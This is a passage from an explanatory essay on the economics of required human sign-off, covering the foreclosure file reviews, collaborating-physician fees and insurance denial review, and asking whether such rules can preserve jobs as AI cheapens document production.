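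Cigna's system could belong to either of the last two groups. According to the former employees, the doctors added nothing to the software's matching of codes. Whether that matching amounted to competent review depends on how many of the denials were correct.

A single workplace can also be between outcomes. At the software company whose programmers tripled their output with AI, the number of reviewers rose by half. People were still reviewing more changes than before, but a growing share of their reviews were silent approvals.

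### What enforcement did to mortgage staffing

Mortgage servicers probably hired more staff as regulators responded to the foreclosure scandal, but the evidence here doesn't show how many people they hired or for how long. GMAC told Congress in 2010 that it had added staff to handle its documents. In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to improve their training and their supervision of outside firms. The 2012 settlement with the five largest servicers required them to give each borrower a single point of contact, which also takes staff.

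Whatever hiring the banks did wasn't enough to satisfy the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Four years after the orders, the OCC said six banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, had still not fully complied, according to National Mortgage News. The problems included failing to respond to borrowers who asked for loan modifications. That could mean the banks had too few people or managed them badly.

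The regulators' orders had a much more visible effect on employment at consulting firms. Each servicer had to hire a firm to check its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, a project called the Independent Foreclosure Review. The US Government Accountability Office's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) reports that seven firms supplied the consultants, and that they had more than 800,000 loans to review by December 2012. One loan file could contain 2,000 pages. A consultant went through it with a list of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether each fee was permissible. One firm's list had about 2,600 questions and another's had 16,000.

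A full review took up to 50 hours. If all 800,000 loans had taken that long, the project would have required 40 million hours, or a year's work for 20,000 people. The actual total was much lower because many loans got a narrower review, but even an average of ten hours per loan would have kept 4,000 people busy for a year. At Stephan's fastest pace, one person could have signed 800,000 documents in less than seven years.

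PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the consultant for four of the servicers, had more than 1,500 professionals on the project at its peak, according to the *Written Testimony of James F. Flanagan* (2013), who led the firm's US financial services practice. These staff received several weeks of training. One group examined each file, a second reviewed and coached the first, and a third re-examined every file with a possible error along with samples of the rest. A separate team then tested the work of all three, which meant that much of the paid work consisted of checking other reviewers.

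HousingWire put the fees at nearly $1 billion for Promontory Financial Group, $465 million for Deloitte and $425 million for PwC. American Banker divided PwC's total into $190 million from US Bank, $175 million from Citigroup and $60 million from SunTrust, so the total apparently excludes the fourth client, GMAC. Even if PwC had kept 1,500 people on the project for the 20 months that most of the reviews lasted, it would have collected $170,000 a year per person. Much of that would have paid for overhead and profit rather than wages.

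The fees are also a poor guide to how many Americans got jobs. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), the record of a hearing on the consultants, Senator Sherrod Brown cited reports that some firms charged as much as $1,500 an hour. He also asked Promontory in writing to confirm reports that it had sent work to employees in countries such as the Philippines. Promontory had not responded by the publication deadline.

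### Why the reviewing jobs ended

The project became too expensive to finish. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that the consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012 and expected to need at least $2 billion more. At the first servicers to settle, consultants had completed about 14% of the files. The OCC estimated that harmed borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion, roughly a third of the cost of identifying them.

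Finishing the reviews would have cost at least $3.7 billion, or about $4,600 per loan. Of the files consultants completed, 6.5% contained an error that had cost the borrower money. At that rate, finding each harmed borrower would have cost around $70,000. The 6.5% figure is unreliable because so few files were complete, and the rate at individual servicers ranged from zero to 23.9%. Even at the highest rate, finding each harmed borrower would have cost more than $19,000.

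The regulators ended the reviews at 13 servicers in January 2013 and at two more that summer. Those 15 companies instead paid $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers. Only OneWest chose to continue the file review. The work had lasted less than two years for most of the consultants' staff.

The settlements also required the servicers to provide $6 billion in help, such as loan modifications, to keep borrowers in their homes. That could have created longer-lasting jobs, but most of the servicers that GAO interviewed expected to meet the requirement without doing more of this work than they already did.

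Paying reviewers this much also didn't guarantee careful reviews. *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* (2013), an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general, found that the OCC itself had not comprehensively tested the consultants' reviews. Brown told the Senate hearing that one of the seven firms had received more than one formal notice to improve but still had not fixed its deficiencies by the time of the settlement.

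This review was unusually expensive because the consultants had to reconstruct what had happened to each loan years earlier and identify every error the servicer had made, including harmless ones. By contrast, spending an hour on the loan file before Stephan signed an affidavit might have cost GMAC $50 in wages. The project's cost is therefore weak evidence about whether a servicer could have afforded to check its documents properly in the first place. The project does show that regulators can quickly create thousands of hours of review work and end it just as quickly when the cost becomes embarrassing.

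### What a signature earns

Stephan wasn't paid by the signature, but at an assumed salary of $60,000 a year, 10,000 signatures a month would work out to 50 cents each. Telemedicine doctors got about $20 for signing a single order. The gap probably reflects how many people were eligible to sign. GMAC could give almost any employee the title of limited signing officer, while a telemarketer who wanted a brace order needed someone with a medical license. Lower risk can't explain Stephan's lower rate, because his signature exposed him to a perjury charge.

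Nurse practitioners also pay for a licensed signature in states that require them to have a collaborating physician. Single Aim's *How Much Does a Collaborating Physician Cost?* gives a range of $500 to $1,200 a month, with most agreements between $700 and $900. *Nurse Practitioner Collaborative Agreements in North Carolina*, by Single Aim's founder, Chris Turitzin, gives $600 to $950 for that state. These figures are useful as market prices, but Single Aim has a commercial interest because it sells services to nurse practitioners who need these agreements.

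The fee buys little of the physician's time. In Indiana, a physician needs about 20 minutes a week, or a little under an hour and a half a month, to read the required 5% of charts for a nurse practitioner who writes prescriptions for 80 patients. At $150 an hour, that time is worth about $217 a month. If the monthly fee is $800, almost $600 of it pays for something other than chart review.

Economists call pay a rent when it exceeds the minimum the recipient would accept for the work, which can happen when the law limits who may do it. Most of this $600 is arguably a rent. In North Carolina, the physician and nurse practitioner must meet monthly for the first six months, then once every six months. If the fee stays the same when the meetings become less frequent, it can't be mainly for the meetings. The state also doesn't limit how many agreements a physician can have, so a physician with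 13 at $800 each would collect $10,400 a month.

The nurse practitioner can't easily refuse to pay, either. DirectShifts' *The Hidden Cost of Hiring an NP in a Supervision State*, a guide from a healthcare staffing company, points out that if the physician leaves, the nurse practitioner can't legally practice until a replacement signs on. It estimates that a nurse practitioner brings in $15,000 to $30,000 a month, so losing three or four weeks of work can cost more than a year's fees.

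The opposite view is that the physician earns the fee by accepting risk and being available. DirectShifts says the physician carries real liability, which is built into the price. The New York emergency physician who signed a physician assistant's note ended up responsible for $2.8 million. The unexplained $600 a month is $7,200 a year, which would cover one judgment of that size in about every 390 years of agreements. If such judgments are more common, the physician is undercharging. The fee is also only 3% to 5% of what DirectShifts says a nurse practitioner brings in, which suggests that physicians compete for these agreements and can't charge whatever they like.

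Carolyn Buppert, a lawyer and nurse, took a narrower approach to the fee in *How Much Should a Collaborating Physician Be Paid?* (2019). According to one reader's summary, it should be the physician's normal hourly rate multiplied by the hours actually spent on work such as phone calls and chart review. The reader thought this would make "a great moonlighting gig". A physician who does no work would earn nothing under this formula, which also leaves out any payment for risk. The New York State Education Department separately warns that collaborating physicians and nurse practitioners may not split fees or pay kickbacks, which should make it harder for a physician to charge a share of the nurse practitioner's income.

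The fee is probably part pay and part rent, in proportions that depend on the physician. A physician who reads the charts, answers calls and acts on problems may well earn $800 a month. John Collip, the Indiana physician who never did the required chart reviews, still carried the legal risk. But skipping them made that risk larger, so it is hard to see why a nurse practitioner should pay him extra for bearing it.

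Medicare also pays extra for a physician's name on a bill. *Frequency Of Indirect Billing To Medicare For Nurse Practitioner And Physician Assistant*, by Auerbach, Neprash and colleagues, describes how a practice can bill a nurse practitioner's visit under a supervising physician. Medicare then pays the full physician rate rather than 85% of it. If the physician rate for a visit is $100, the practice gets an extra $15. A practice with 80 such visits a week would receive $5,200 more a month, several times the usual collaboration fee. Medicare attaches conditions to such billing, but the extra payment doesn't depend on how many minutes the physician spends.

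These agreements between physicians and nurse practitioners support very few full-time jobs. Chart review takes under an hour and a half a month per nurse practitioner, so one physician would need about 110 of them to fill a 160-hour month. Requiring an agreement can also reduce paid work, because a nurse practitioner who can't find a physician to sign one has to stop seeing patients.

### Can sign-off rules keep people employed?

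The best argument that approval requirements can sustain paid human work is that AI makes documents cheap to produce, so companies and individuals will produce many more of them. Wherever the law requires a licensed person's judgment, as California does for insurance denials, the employer can't assign that judgment to software, however good it becomes. The number of review jobs would then grow unless the time spent on each document fell as fast as volume rose. In the Cigna example, review time fell by 80% and the insurer still needed twice as many doctors.

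This argument holds only if regulators enforce the review, which they could do with a daily limit like the one for Pap smears. An insurance doctor who spends a minute on each denial can sign 480 in an eight-hour day. If a state made that the legal maximum, an insurer with three million denials in two months would need at least 150 doctors, and an inspector could check compliance by counting signatures. Employers could also find reviewers fairly quickly for work that doesn't require a scarce license, as PwC did when it put more than 1,500 people on the foreclosure files.

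The best argument against this is that reviewers would find fewer errors as AI improves, so each one would cost more to catch. If 2% of items are wrong, a doctor who is paid $150 an hour, spends five minutes on each item and catches 80% of the errors costs about $780 per error caught. If AI reduces the error rate to 0.02%, that rises to about $78,000. Employers would have a stronger and stronger argument for dropping the review requirement, and many states already don't require physicians to supervise most nurse practitioners.

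Competition also pushes insurers to employ fewer reviewers. Alan Muney, who helped create Cigna's system, told ProPublica that his team had earlier built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, which didn't directly say whether it uses such a system. An insurer that hires 75 doctors to read files has to compete with any rival that hires one to sign off without reading them. Even a strict rule for denials doesn't guarantee those 75 jobs, because an insurer can let software approve low-cost claims and stop denying them.

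The foreclosure review is the most discouraging precedent. Regulators had already found serious failures, the public was angry, and the servicers had to pay for the reviewers. Even so, the work lasted less than two years at most of the companies. Regulators stopped it because paying every borrower was faster and cheaper than finding out which ones the servicers had harmed. AI's mistakes may be much rarer than the servicers' were, which would make it even harder to justify paying people to look for them.
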